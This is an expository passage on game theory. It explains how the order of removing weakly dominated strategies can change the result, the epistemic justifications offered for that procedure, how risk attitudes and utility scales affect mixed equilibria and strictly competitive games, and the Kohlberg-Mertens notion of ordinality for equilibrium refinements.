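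Dominance by pure strategies and dominance by mixtures differ more when one player has many more strategies than the other. If Row has two strategies, each of Column's n strategies is a point in a square, whose coordinates are his payoffs against the two rows. The strategies that no mixture dominates are corners on the upper right of the smallest convex shape containing all the points. A theorem of Alfréd Rényi and Rolf Sulanke about random points in a polygon implies that when n is 100, about four strategies on average are undominated by mixtures, compared with about five undominated by pure strategies. As n grows, the ratio of the first number to the second approaches two thirds.

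These figures depend on the distribution of the payoffs as well as on the rankings. If the distribution were so skewed that the best payoff in each column was many times larger than the others, the 20-by-20 game would usually have about four rationalizable rows, even though every ranking would be as likely as before.

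## Repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies

Repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies often leaves many strategies in place. Removing weakly dominated strategies repeatedly can lead to much sharper predictions, but the result may depend on the order of removal, even if the payoffs are ordinal and only pure strategies can dominate. If mixed strategies can dominate too, the result may also depend on the utility scale, as in the three-column version of the betting game.

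### The order of removal

In this game, M weakly dominates both T and B:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If we remove T first, R weakly dominates L, because Column is indifferent between them against M and prefers R against B. Removing L leaves (M, R) and (B, R), so Row gets 2. If we remove B first, L weakly dominates R, because Column is still indifferent against M but prefers L against T. Removing R leaves (T, L) and (M, L), so Row gets 1. Every step uses only the players' rankings, so changing the utility scale cannot settle which answer is right.

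Many game theorists avoid the ambiguity by removing all weakly dominated strategies at once in each round. In this example, that leaves M with both L and R. But this is only a convention, and it gives the players no reason to think in that order.

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games in which the order of removal doesn't affect the players' payoffs. Their condition, as stated by Apt (2018) in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, is that whenever a player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given what the others do, everyone else must be indifferent too. The game above violates this condition because, when Row plays M, Column is indifferent between L and R but Row isn't.

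Two-player zero-sum games satisfy the condition because one player's gain is the other's loss. So do games with perfect information in which nobody is indifferent between two endings, since two strategies that give the player choosing between them the same payoff must then lead to the same ending. The condition concerns only ties, so the rankings are enough to check it.

Even when the condition holds, different orders of removal may leave different strategies. Suppose Row chooses U or D, Column chooses L or R, and both get 1 unless they play (D, R), which gives them 0. Removing D first leaves (U, L) and (U, R), while removing R first leaves (U, L) and (D, L). Both players get 1 in either case. The two remaining games are identical once we merge strategies that give everyone the same payoffs and ignore the strategies' names.

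For games that violate the condition, Marx and Swinkels proposed nice weak dominance. One strategy nicely dominates another if it weakly dominates it and any tie between them for the player choosing is also a tie for everyone else. The order of removal again does not affect payoffs, and the remaining game contains any game that ordinary weak dominance could leave, in any order, apart from duplicate strategies. In the three-row game, M nicely dominates T and B, but the process then stops because Column's choice between L and R affects Row's payoff, which could still be 1 or 2. Marx and Swinkels also proved versions for mixed dominance, where the relevant ties include those between a strategy and a mixture, which depend on the utility scale.

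*Root Dominance* (Patty, 2021) makes the order of removal irrelevant by requiring more of a dominating strategy. It must weakly dominate the other strategy and also be strictly better whenever an opponent plays a best reply to the dominating strategy. In the three-row game, L and R are both best replies to M, but M only ties with T against L and with B against R, so this procedure removes nothing.

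### Why common knowledge does not justify the procedure

Fixing the order would still leave the question of why rational players should end up where the procedure does. Hillas and Samet explain the difficulty with a game in which only one order is possible:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| B | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

T weakly dominates B. If Column knows that Row will therefore play T, he should play L, which leaves only (T, L). But if Row knows that Column will play L, she gets 2 from either row, so she no longer has the reason to avoid B that the argument started from.

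Strict dominance doesn't have this problem, because a strategy that is better than another in every column a player considers possible is still better when she rules some of them out. Weak dominance can disappear when she rules out the only columns where the strategies differ. *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (2010) proves a theorem linking common knowledge of rationality to repeated elimination, for notions of rationality that behave like strict dominance in this respect. It also shows that the corresponding statement fails for weak dominance.

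It still makes sense to suppose it is common knowledge that nobody plays a strategy that is weakly dominated given what she knows, and to ask what can happen under that assumption.

### Removing cells instead of strategies

Hillas and Samet's answer is to remove individual cells of the table, or strategy profiles, instead of whole rows and columns. They call the cells to remove flaws. Let A be the set of cells that remain. A cell in A is a flaw if one of the players has another strategy that meets two conditions:

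- it dominates her current strategy on the columns that A still pairs with that strategy;
- it gives her a higher payoff than her current strategy in this particular cell.

There are four kinds of flaw, one for each kind of dominance.

With weak dominance by a pure strategy, the process runs as follows in the two-by-two game:

1. T weakly dominates B and is better in column R, so (B, R) is a flaw. (B, L) is not, because T and B tie there.
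2. R now remains only in (T, R), where Column would rather play L. (T, R) is therefore a flaw.
3. In the remaining cells, (T, L) and (B, L), Row has no reason to switch. Column would do better with R against B but worse against T, so L is not dominated. The process stops.

The first step is safe whatever the players know. If Column plays R, Row can't know that he won't, so B is weakly dominated given what she knows. If he plays L, she may know that, and then B is as good as T.

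A flaw remains a flaw as other cells are removed, because its own column still counts in the comparison. The order of removal therefore doesn't matter, even for weak dominance. In the three-row game, the weak flaws are (T, R) and (B, L). Removing them leaves the four cells that the two orders produced between them, all of which are Nash equilibria. A pure equilibrium is never a flaw, because no player can do better in that cell by switching.

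Hillas and Samet prove the same theorem for all four kinds of dominance. Suppose it is common knowledge that nobody plays a strategy that is dominated, in the chosen sense, given what she knows. Then the cells that can occur are exactly those that survive repeated removal of the corresponding flaws.

Only these cells can occur because a player who chose her part of a flaw would be playing a dominated strategy. Everyone knows that this won't happen, so everyone can rule out the flaws and apply the same reasoning to the remaining cells. For the converse, suppose that any surviving cell may occur and that each player knows only her own strategy. If her strategy were dominated on the columns she considers possible, one of the surviving cells would be a flaw and would have been removed. In the two-by-two game, Row then knows that Column plays L, while Column doesn't know whether Row plays T or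 B.

For strict dominance, removing flaws gives the same result as removing strategies. For weak dominance, removing flaws leaves at least as much as removing strategies in any order, but never more than repeated strict dominance does. Both versions depend only on the ranking of outcomes if the dominating strategies must be pure, but on cardinal payoffs if they can be mixed. In the three-column betting game, for example, (B, L) and (B, R) are weak flaws for Row if γ is below 1, but not if it is higher.

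### From cardinal to ordinal versions

Robert Stalnaker introduced the removal of cells in 1994 for players who maximise expected payoffs. His version uses weak dominance by mixed strategies, so it depends on the utility scale. In *A Syntactic Approach to Rationality in Games* (2008), Bonanno developed an ordinal version in which only pure strategies can dominate. The cells it removes, which he called inferior profiles, are the same as Hillas and Samet's weak flaws for pure dominance. The players in his theory don't need probabilities. A player is irrational if she knows that another strategy is at least as good as hers and considers it possible that it is better.

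Trost, in *An Epistemic Characterization of Iterated Deletion of Inferior Strategy Profiles*, the conference version of an article from 2013, compares the two approaches in this game:

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 |
| d | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| m | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the ordinal version, c weakly dominates l, which removes (u, l) and (d, l). Only c and r now remain against d, and u is better than d against both, which removes (d, c) and (d, r). Strategy r is then at least as good for Column as c against u and m, and better against u, which removes (u, c). This leaves (u, r) and all of row m.

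Stalnaker's version leaves only (u, r). A mixture of u with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4 has expected payoffs of 2.2, 2.2 and 2.8 in the three columns, so it strictly dominates m. This result depends on the utility scale. If Row's payoff from m were 2.5 instead of 2, the ranking would be the same, but no mixture would dominate m, and Stalnaker's version would leave the same four cells as Bonanno's.

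Trost treats the payoffs as money and asks what the players believe about each other's attitudes to it. If they commonly believe that everyone maximises expected money, Stalnaker's version describes what can happen. If they commonly believe only that everyone maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less, Bonanno's version applies. In both cases, they must also commonly believe that everyone's beliefs are correct, and at least one player's beliefs must actually be correct.

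### When beliefs can be false

Requiring players' beliefs to be correct matters more for weak dominance than for strict dominance. Bonanno shows that if players avoid only strategies that they believe to be strictly worse than some other pure strategy, common belief and common knowledge of this rule allow the same outcomes. With weak dominance, the outcomes allowed by common belief and common knowledge differ.

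In *Common belief of weak-dominance rationality in strategic-form games* (2018), Giacomo Bonanno and Elias Tsakas study this difference for ordinal payoffs and beliefs without probabilities. Each player's belief is a set of columns that she considers possible, and she avoids strategies that a pure strategy weakly dominates on that set. If it is common belief that everyone does so, the possible outcomes are those that survive repeated removal of Börgers-dominated strategies. If beliefs must also be true, the possible outcomes are those that survive repeated removal of inferior profiles.

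In Hillas and Samet's game, no strategy is Börgers-dominated, because T and B tie when only column L is considered, and neither of Column's strategies dominates the other. Common belief therefore allows all four cells, including (B, R). Row may be certain that Column will play L, and so be willing to play B. If Column correctly expects B, he plays R. Row's belief is then false, but B is not dominated on the columns she considers possible. If her belief must be true, she can't rule out R when Column plays it, so (B, R) can't occur.

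Bonanno and Tsakas (2017), in *Qualitative analysis of common belief of rationality in strategic-form games*, rank the three ordinal procedures by how many strategy profiles they leave. Removing inferior profiles never leaves more profiles than repeated Börgers dominance, which never leaves more than repeated strict dominance by pure strategies.

### Doubts about the payoffs

The results so far assume that players are certain of each other's rankings, but not necessarily of their full utilities. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, conclude that if each player has a small doubt about the others' payoffs, we can remove weakly dominated strategies in the first round, but only strictly dominated ones after that.

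Removing weakly dominated strategies in the first round is justified because each player knows her own payoffs. In later rounds, players must rely on what they know about other players' payoffs. A small doubt about those payoffs can overturn weak dominance, where strategies may tie in most columns, but not strict dominance.

Dekel and Fudenberg prove this with games in which each player is very likely to be "sane", with the stated payoffs, but may be "crazy" and indifferent between all her strategies. A crazy player might do anything, so a sane player can't rule out any of her opponent's strategies. In Hillas and Samet's game, Row is therefore no longer certain of L, which breaks the tie between T and B. She plays T, and Column replies with L. Doubt about the opponent's payoffs thus leads to the same prediction as repeated weak dominance, a prediction that common knowledge didn't justify.

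Doubt can also block a later round of removal. In the earlier outside-option game, strict dominance removes Ann's plan to go in and play D. R is then weakly dominated for Bob because it does as well as L if Ann stays out and worse if she goes in and plays T. Repeated weak dominance removes R, which leads to the forward-induction outcome, where Ann goes in and plays T. But suppose Bob expects a sane Ann to stay out. Then his choice matters only if she is crazy, and if he thinks a crazy Ann is as likely to play D as T, he should choose R. A sane Ann who expects R does better by staying out.

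A similar argument explains why Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that two people play a known number of times, although no Nash equilibrium of that game does. (In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better for each player in a single round, but both do better if both cooperate.)

Börgers's theorem assumes that players know each other's rankings but not each other's attitudes to risk. Dekel and Fudenberg instead assume that players are almost certain of each other's cardinal payoffs but can't entirely rule out a different ranking. Their procedure also uses mixed dominance, so it still depends on the utility scale.

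*Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games* (de Bruin, 2008) models the doubt without probabilities. Each player knows that every payoff of her opponent lies in a small set of numbers around the true value. The sets are small enough for her to recognise strict dominance, but she may misjudge weak dominance because she can't tell whether two close payoffs are equal. If all this is common knowledge, and everyone avoids weakly dominated strategies, each player works out which of her opponent's strategies survive repeated strict dominance, and then repeatedly removes her own strategies that are weakly dominated against those that remain at each stage.

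In Hillas and Samet's game, Row knows her own payoffs and avoids B. But Column can't be sure that T and B give her the same payoff against L. B may be slightly better, so he can't rule out her playing it, and R remains a reasonable choice for him. In Dekel and Fudenberg, Column also doubts the stated payoffs, but he considers them so likely to be correct that he chooses L.

The same two-by-two game thus has different possible outcomes under each assumption:

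| What the players know or believe about each other | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Common knowledge that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy | (T, L), (B, L) |
| Common belief in this, where beliefs may be false | all four cells |
| A small probability that payoffs differ from those stated | (T, L) |
| Approximate knowledge of payoffs, without probabilities | (T, L), (T, R) |

### What the standard procedure requires

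In *Admissibility in Games* (2008), Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler look for assumptions that justify repeated weak dominance itself. They have to resolve a conflict that Larry Samuelson pointed out in 1992. To avoid every weakly dominated strategy, a player should give every column some probability, but if she is convinced that her opponent is rational, she should give some columns zero probability.

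Brandenburger and colleagues' solution is to let players have a sequence of hypotheses, each infinitely more likely than the next. In Hillas and Samet's game, Row's first hypothesis may be that Column plays L, and her second that Column plays R. T and B tie under the first hypothesis, so she uses the second to break the tie and chooses T. She hasn't excluded R, but she considers it infinitely less likely than L. Brandenburger and colleagues say that a player assumes something if she considers it infinitely more likely to be true than false. Their players assume that the others are rational, assume that the others assume this, and so on.

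These assumptions don't yet single out the standard procedure. In the outside-option game, Bob may assume that Ann will stay out, but consider D infinitely more likely than T if she doesn't. He then plays R, and Ann, who expects this, stays out. Both are rational and assume that the other is rational.

To rule this out, Brandenburger and colleagues require the model to include every possible state of mind that excludes nothing, and at least one that excludes something. The model then includes an Ann who expects L and rationally plays T. No rational Ann plays D, so if Bob assumes that she is rational, he must consider T infinitely more likely than D, and he plays L. In general, rationality and m levels of assumptions about it give exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of removing weakly dominated strategies.

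A finite game needs only finitely many rounds, but the number varies from game to game, so covering every game would require assumptions that continue without end. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that this is impossible in a rich model that also meets a continuity condition, unless a player's strategies are all equivalent. Each further assumption requires another level of likelihood, but a player has only a finite sequence of hypotheses. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) instead uses a logical operator for "all I know", but it too defines the procedure with mixed dominance.

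Players' choices can depend on cardinal payoffs even though hypotheses are ranked by likelihood, because each hypothesis is a probability distribution and players compare expected payoffs under it. Suppose that in the three-column betting game, Row's main hypothesis is that Column plays S, which gives her 0 whatever she does. If her second hypothesis makes L and R equally likely, T and M each have an expected payoff of 1 under it, so she chooses B if γ is 1.4 but not if γ is 0.8. If her second hypothesis is instead that Column plays L for certain, she chooses T for every γ between 0 and 2.

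## Nash equilibrium and its refinements

To check whether a combination of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium, we need only know how each player ranks her own strategies against each combination of the other players' strategies. Any strictly increasing transformation of a player's payoffs, even a different one for each combination of the others' strategies, therefore leaves the set of pure equilibria unchanged.

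Rankings can also be enough to prove that a pure equilibrium exists. *Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games* gives existence results for games in which a small change of strategy can make payoffs jump. It states the results for pure equilibria in terms of the players' preferences alone and calls these results "entirely ordinal, as they should be".

### Whose payoffs fix the probabilities

Many games have no pure equilibrium, including this one:

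| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| B | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |

Row prefers T against L and B against R, while Column prefers R against T and L against B. In every cell, one player wants to switch, so any equilibrium must be mixed. A player mixes only if she is indifferent between the strategies she mixes. If Column plays L with probability q, Row gets 4q + (1 − q) from T and 2q + 3(1 − q) from B. These are equal when q = 1/2. Similarly, Column is indifferent only if Row plays T with probability 1/2.

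Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If Row's payoff from T exceeds that from B by g in column L, and her payoff from B exceeds that from T by h in column R, then Column's odds of playing L to R must be h to g. The ranking guarantees that g and h are positive, so for every compatible utility function the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players mix. But the ranking doesn't fix the ratio of h to g, so q, the probability of L, could be any number between 0 and 1.

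For example, replacing Row's payoffs u by exp(ku), with k > 0, makes her risk-seeking. The odds of L to R become

(e^(3k) − e^k) / (e^(4k) − e^(2k)) = e^(−k),

so q = 1/(1 + e^k). If we make her risk-averse with −exp(−ku) instead, the odds are e^k and q = 1/(1 + e^(−k)). At k = 1, Column plays L about 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. T is the riskier row, since it pays 4 or 1 while B pays 2 or 3. The more Row dislikes risk, the likelier L has to be to keep her willing to play T.

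An odd consequence is that, if the numbers are sums of money, a player can win more on average by becoming more risk-averse. Suppose Row becomes more risk-averse while Column remains risk-neutral. Row still plays T half the time, because her mixture depends on Column's utilities, but Column plays L more often. Row wins 3 on average when Column plays L and 2 when he plays R, so her expected winnings rise from 2.5 towards 3 as she becomes more risk-averse. *The Role of Attitude Toward Risk in Strictly Competitive Decision-Making Situations* (1978) finds that the same can happen in two-by-two games where one player's monetary gain is the other's loss. It also concludes that no simple rule of thumb describes how risk attitudes affect strategies and winnings.

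### Extreme attitudes to risk

If we apply exp(ku) to both players' payoffs in the cyclic game, T and L each have probability 1/(1 + e^k), so the equilibrium approaches (B, R) as k grows. With −exp(−ku), it approaches (T, L). Weinstein found more generally that in generic two-player games, every equilibrium is close to a pure profile when players are extremely risk-loving or risk-averse.

To see why, suppose that neither player is indifferent between any two cells, and that both have payoffs exp(ku). Take an equilibrium in which Column mixes over m columns, playing column c with probability p(c). All the rows that Row uses have the same expected utility, V. For each such row r, V is the sum of p(c)·exp(k·u(r, c)) over the m columns, so at least one column contributes V/m or more. Call one such column the row's main column.

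If k is high enough, two rows can't have the same main column. If they did, the row with the higher payoff there would receive at least exp(kδ) times as much from that column as the other row, where δ is the smallest difference between two of Row's payoffs. Once exp(kδ) is greater than m, this amount would be more than V. Column therefore uses at least as many strategies as Row. The same argument with the players swapped shows that Row uses at least as many as Column, so the numbers are equal, and each column is the main column of exactly one row.

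It follows that p(c) is within a factor of m of V·exp(−k·u(r, c)), where r is the row whose main column is c. No two of the payoffs u(r, c) are equal, so as k grows, the column with the lowest one gets nearly all the probability. Row r is also the best row in use against c, since a better one would get more than V from that column alone. Column's mixture therefore concentrates on the column where Row's best payoff among the rows in use is lowest. In the cyclic game, Row's best payoff is 4 in column L and 3 in column R, so Column's mixture concentrates on R.

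For risk-averse players, we can apply the same argument to exp(−ku), with the signs reversed. Column's mixture then concentrates on the column where Row's worst payoff is highest, which is L in the cyclic game. Both limits depend only on how the players rank the cells, but finding them requires the full ranking, because payoffs in different columns must be compared. With three or more players, the opponents' choices can combine into more columns than there are rows, so the counting step fails.

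The limiting profile need not be an equilibrium. At (B, R), Column gets 1 but would get 3 by playing L. When k is 3, however, Row still plays T about 5% of the time, and the small chance of getting 4 makes R as attractive as L to a risk-seeking Column. Guarino and Ziegler (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance*, explain a similar gap for rationalizability, where the limit as players become ever more risk-averse can differ from the prediction for players who consider only the worst case.

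A mixed equilibrium can also be independent of the utility scale when payoffs are tied. In matching pennies, each player either wins or loses, so the equilibrium probabilities stay at 1/2 under every utility function that ranks winning above losing.

### When the number of equilibria changes

In the betting game, the number of equilibria depends on the utility scale. Row can bet on L (T), bet on R (M), or receive γ for certain (B). Column gets 1 for playing L when Row bets or R when Row plays B, and 0 otherwise.

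If γ is below 1, only T and L are rationalizable, so (T, L) is the only equilibrium.

If γ is above 1, (T, L) is still an equilibrium, but there are two more. In both, Row plays B half the time, because otherwise Column would not be willing to mix. Row must also be indifferent between B and the bet she makes the rest of the time. This requires Column to play L with probability γ/2 if she bets on L, and with probability 1 − γ/2 if she bets on R. With γ = 1.4, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Row's caution makes these equilibria possible, but she gets only γ in them, compared with 2 in (T, L), and Column gets 1/2 instead of 1.

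At γ = 1, the game has infinitely many equilibria. If L and R are equally likely, all three of Row's strategies have an expected payoff of 1, so she can play B half the time and divide the other half between T and M in any proportion.

As γ approaches 2, Column's probability of playing L in the mixed equilibria approaches 1 or 0, but Row still plays B half the time. Column has only two payoff levels, so changing his attitude to risk can't affect Row's probabilities. The game isn't generic, and Weinstein's result doesn't apply.

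### Zero-sum games and opposed preferences

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees a certain expected payoff whatever the other does, and the two guaranteed payoffs also add up to zero. Every equilibrium therefore gives each player exactly the guaranteed payoff. This need not hold if the players rank the cells in opposite ways but their payoffs don't add up to zero.

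If two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, those rankings are enough to make each player indifferent between any two pure equilibria. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are pure equilibria. Row likes (x, y) at least as much as (x′, y), or she would switch rows. Column likes (x′, y′) at least as much as (x′, y), or he would switch columns. Since Row's ranking is the opposite of his, she likes (x′, y) at least as much as (x′, y′), and therefore likes (x, y) at least as much as (x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the reverse, so Row is indifferent between them, and so is Column.

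Mixed equilibria are different, as this game shows:

| | L | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 1, 3 |
| M | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | 1, 3 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Row and Column rank the cells in opposite orders. (B, S) is an equilibrium that gives each player 2. In another equilibrium, Row tosses a coin between T and M, and Column tosses one between L and R. Each then expects 4, and would expect only 3 if Row switched to B or Column switched to S. Both players therefore prefer this equilibrium to (B, S), which can't happen in a zero-sum game. Row's coin toss guarantees her only 1, because Column could play S, while B guarantees her 2.

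If we replace each 8 with 4, the players rank the cells as before, but their payoffs in each cell now add up to 4. Subtracting 4 from all of Column's payoffs makes the game zero-sum, and (B, S) is its only equilibrium. With the original payoffs, both players like risk enough to prefer a fair gamble between the extreme outcomes to any outcome in between. They therefore agree about some gambles, even though they rank any two outcomes in opposite order unless both are indifferent between them.

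In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou therefore use a stronger condition. They call a game strictly competitive if the players' preferences are opposed over all pairs of mixed strategies, and they prove that any such game is zero-sum after a positive affine transformation of the payoffs. Robert Aumann had asserted this in 1987, but Adler and colleagues knew of no published proof.

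One of their two proofs goes as follows. Let u be Row's payoff and v be minus Column's payoff, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the players' preferences are opposed, u and v rank all mixed profiles the same way, and we want to show that u and v are identical. They have the same best and worst cells, so they are equal there. Suppose they differ somewhere, and let s be the cell where the gap between them is largest. Shifting the players' probabilities gradually from a worst cell to a best cell takes us through a mixed profile where u has the same value as at s. Row is indifferent between that profile and s, so Column must be too, and v also has the same value at both. The gap at the mixed profile therefore equals the gap at s. But it is also an average of the gaps in several cells, including the best cell, where the gap is zero. Since no cell has a larger gap than s, this average must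 be smaller than the gap at s, which is a contradiction.

If the players had opposed preferences over every gamble on the cells, the result would follow directly from the uniqueness of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The theorem's assumption is weaker, because independent mixing can't produce every gamble. For instance, a coin toss between (T, L) and (M, R) requires the players to coordinate.

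Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem to all two-player games with convex strategy sets and payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy. One of their proofs starts with two profiles that have different payoffs, which determine a straight line relating Column's payoff to Row's. These two profiles and any third generate a game with at most three strategies per player. The earlier theorem applies to that game, so the third profile's payoffs lie on the same line. Khan and colleagues also warn that opposed preferences over pure profiles don't always imply opposed preferences over mixed ones.

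The theorem implies that strict competition over money is a restrictive assumption. Suppose Column pays Row an amount u, and Row's utility is −exp(−ku). If more than two amounts are possible, the game is strictly competitive only if Column's utility over those amounts is a positive affine transformation of exp(−ku), which means that Column must be exactly as risk-seeking as Row is risk-averse.

### Ordinality as a test of solution concepts

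Game theorists also use "ordinality" for the requirement that a solution concept treat two games alike if they give every player the same best choices for every belief. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced this sense in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), where they ask which behaviour in a game is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody who expects it has a reason to depart from it. The answer should depend only on the players' incentives. This sense has little to do with ranking outcomes, because players still maximise expected utility and their payoffs are therefore cardinal.

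Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, illustrate the idea with the stag hunt:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| B | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

Subtracting 7 from Row's payoffs in column L, and from Column's payoffs when Row plays T, gives another game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

In both games, Row prefers T exactly when the probability of L is above 0.8, and Column's choice has the same threshold. Ordinality in this sense therefore requires the same solution for both. But the games have different ordinal payoffs, because both players like (T, L) best in the original game and (B, R) best in the new one. Conversely, if we raise each 9 in the original game to 20, both players rank the cells as before but the threshold falls to about 0.38, so neither notion of ordinality implies the other.

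Kohlberg and Mertens want solutions to avoid weakly dominated strategies too, so they consider only admissible best replies. Roughly, a strategy is an admissible best reply to a belief if it is also optimal against beliefs arbitrarily close to it that rule nothing out. The full definition treats a player's mixed strategies as the available choices, and it calls two games equivalent if some relabelling of those choices turns the admissible best replies of one into those of the other. Mertens (2004), in *Ordinality in non cooperative games*, which first circulated in 1987, describes the resulting concept as "highly abstract and apparently unmanageable", but then finds a simple way to apply it. As Hillas and Kohlberg explain, a solution is ordinal if none of the following makes a difference to it:

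- changing the payoffs without changing any player's best replies to fully mixed strategies, which give every pure strategy positive probability;
- renaming the pure strategies;
- adding or deleting a pure strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of others.

If players' beliefs can treat their opponents' choices as correlated, the change of payoffs must also preserve best replies to correlated strategies.

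### Which equilibrium concepts are ordinal

Nash equilibrium is ordinal if ordinality is defined by all best replies, but not if it is defined by admissible ones only. In Hillas and Samet's game from the discussion of weak dominance, T gives Row 2 against L and 3 against R, while B always gives her 2. Column prefers L against T and R against B, by the same margin. It is therefore an equilibrium for Column to play L and Row to play T at least half the time. Lowering Row's payoff from B against L to 1 leaves T as her only best reply to every fully mixed strategy, so the two games are equivalent in Mertens's sense, but (T, L) is the only Nash equilibrium of the new game.

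Refinements of Nash equilibrium add requirements that rule out implausible equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg compare several of them:

| Refinement | What it requires | Is it ordinal in Mertens's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form perfect equilibrium | Strategies are also best replies to some fully mixed strategies arbitrarily close to the equilibrium | Yes |
| Proper equilibrium | The same, with costlier mistakes much less likely than cheaper ones | No, because adding a mixture as a new strategy can change it |
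| Sequential equilibrium | Every choice is optimal when its turn comes, given suitable beliefs about earlier moves | No, because it depends on how the moves are arranged |
| Extensive-form perfect equilibrium | Strategies remain optimal if players may make small mistakes at every move | No, for the same reason |
| Quasi-perfect equilibrium | The same, but players disregard their own future mistakes | No, for the same reason |

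Normal-form perfect equilibrium passes the test but doesn't always respect backward induction. An example from Kohlberg and Mertens shows why an ordinal concept has trouble with backward induction if it has to select a single equilibrium. The game is zero-sum, so the table gives only Row's payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 |
| M | 2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 2 |

Row moves first and can end the game by choosing T. If she continues, she chooses M, B or a further option, Y. Y ends the game with probability α (0 < α < 1), giving the same payoffs as T. Otherwise, Y has the same effect as M. If the game hasn't ended, Column chooses L or R without knowing what Row chose.

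Y is equivalent to a mixture of T and M, so we can leave it out of the table. The table is then the same for every α. In its Nash equilibria, Row plays T, and Column plays L with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4.

Sequential equilibrium also requires Column's choice to make sense if Row continues. She can then no longer choose T outright. If L and R were equally likely, M and B would each be worth 0 to her, while Y would be worth α, so she would use Y rather than M. Against L and R respectively, Y pays her 2 − α and 3α − 2, while B pays −2 and 2. She is indifferent between Y and B only if Column plays L with probability

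q = (4 − 3α) / (8 − 4α).

This is close to 1/2 if α is near 0, equals 5/12 if α = 1/2, and is close to 1/4 if α is near 1. Continuing is worth α/(2 − α) to Row, which is less than 1, so she chooses T at the start. Every α gives the same table and outcome but a different sequential equilibrium. A solution concept that selects one equilibrium therefore can't agree with backward induction for every α and also depend only on the table.

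### Sets of equilibria as solutions

Kohlberg and Mertens conclude that a solution should be a set of equilibria. The result of deleting dominated strategies can depend on which one we delete first. Suppose that Row's strategy T pays Row 3 against L and 2 against R, and pays Column 2 against both. M pays each player 1 against L and 0 against R, while B pays each player 0 against L and 1 against R. T strictly dominates M and B. If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R and we are left with (T, L), but if we delete M first, R weakly dominates L and we are left with (T, R). So a solution that avoids weakly dominated strategies and doesn't depend on which dominated strategy we delete can't be a single equilibrium.

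One could instead give up ordinality or backward induction. Hillas and Kohlberg prefer to let a solution be a set of equilibria rather than a single one, though they call their understanding of the issue "very incomplete and sketchy". They think each set should at least be connected, so that all its equilibria represent one pattern of behaviour. In the example with Y, this would allow a single solution in which Row takes T and Column's plan is not fully specified.

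Kohlberg and Mertens called such solutions stable sets, and Mertens later revised the definition. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) proves that, in games with finitely many equilibrium outcomes, any solution concept satisfying the paper's axioms selects only outcomes associated with stable sets.

Dries Vermeulen and Mathijs Jansen studied the subject in *Ordinality of solutions of noncooperative games* (2000), and in 2001 they published an ordinal selection from Hillas's variant of stable sets. *Ordinal Games* cites the 2000 paper but uses "ordinal" in a different sense, for games whose players only rank outcomes, so a search for work on "ordinal" solutions will turn up both meanings.

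Ordinality in Mertens's sense includes a weaker requirement, invariance, under which duplicate strategies should not affect the solution. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) examines invariance in games with infinitely many strategies. Its definition agrees with Selten's (1975) when strategy sets are finite, but even invariance can fail when they are infinite.

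In one of their examples, Row always gets 0 from U and 1 from D. Column chooses a positive whole number or infinity. Both 1 and infinity always give him 0, so they are duplicates. Any other number n gives him 1/n against U and −1/n² against D. If he thinks Row will play U by mistake with a small probability ε, a large enough n has a positive expected payoff, ε/n − (1 − ε)/n², and his best choice is about 2/ε. As ε shrinks, this choice tends to infinity, not to 1. The only perfect equilibrium is therefore D together with infinity, even though 1 would give both players the same payoffs.

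Flesch and colleagues restore a weak form of invariance by allowing finitely additive strategies, which can spread probability over the whole numbers while giving each number a probability of zero. With these strategies, every perfect equilibrium remains perfect when we merge duplicate pure strategies, but an equilibrium that is perfect after merging may not have been perfect before. In the modified example, all the strategies that give each number zero probability have the same payoffs, yet only some of them are part of a perfect equilibrium.

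## Mixed equilibrium for players who only rank outcomes

In a game without a pure equilibrium, the standard solution makes each player indifferent between the strategies she mixes, which requires cardinal payoffs. Several theorists have looked for a substitute that works when players can only rank the outcomes. The cyclic game from the discussion of Nash equilibrium makes a good test. Its numbers now stand only for ranks, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

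| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| B | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |

### Comparing gambles by stochastic dominance

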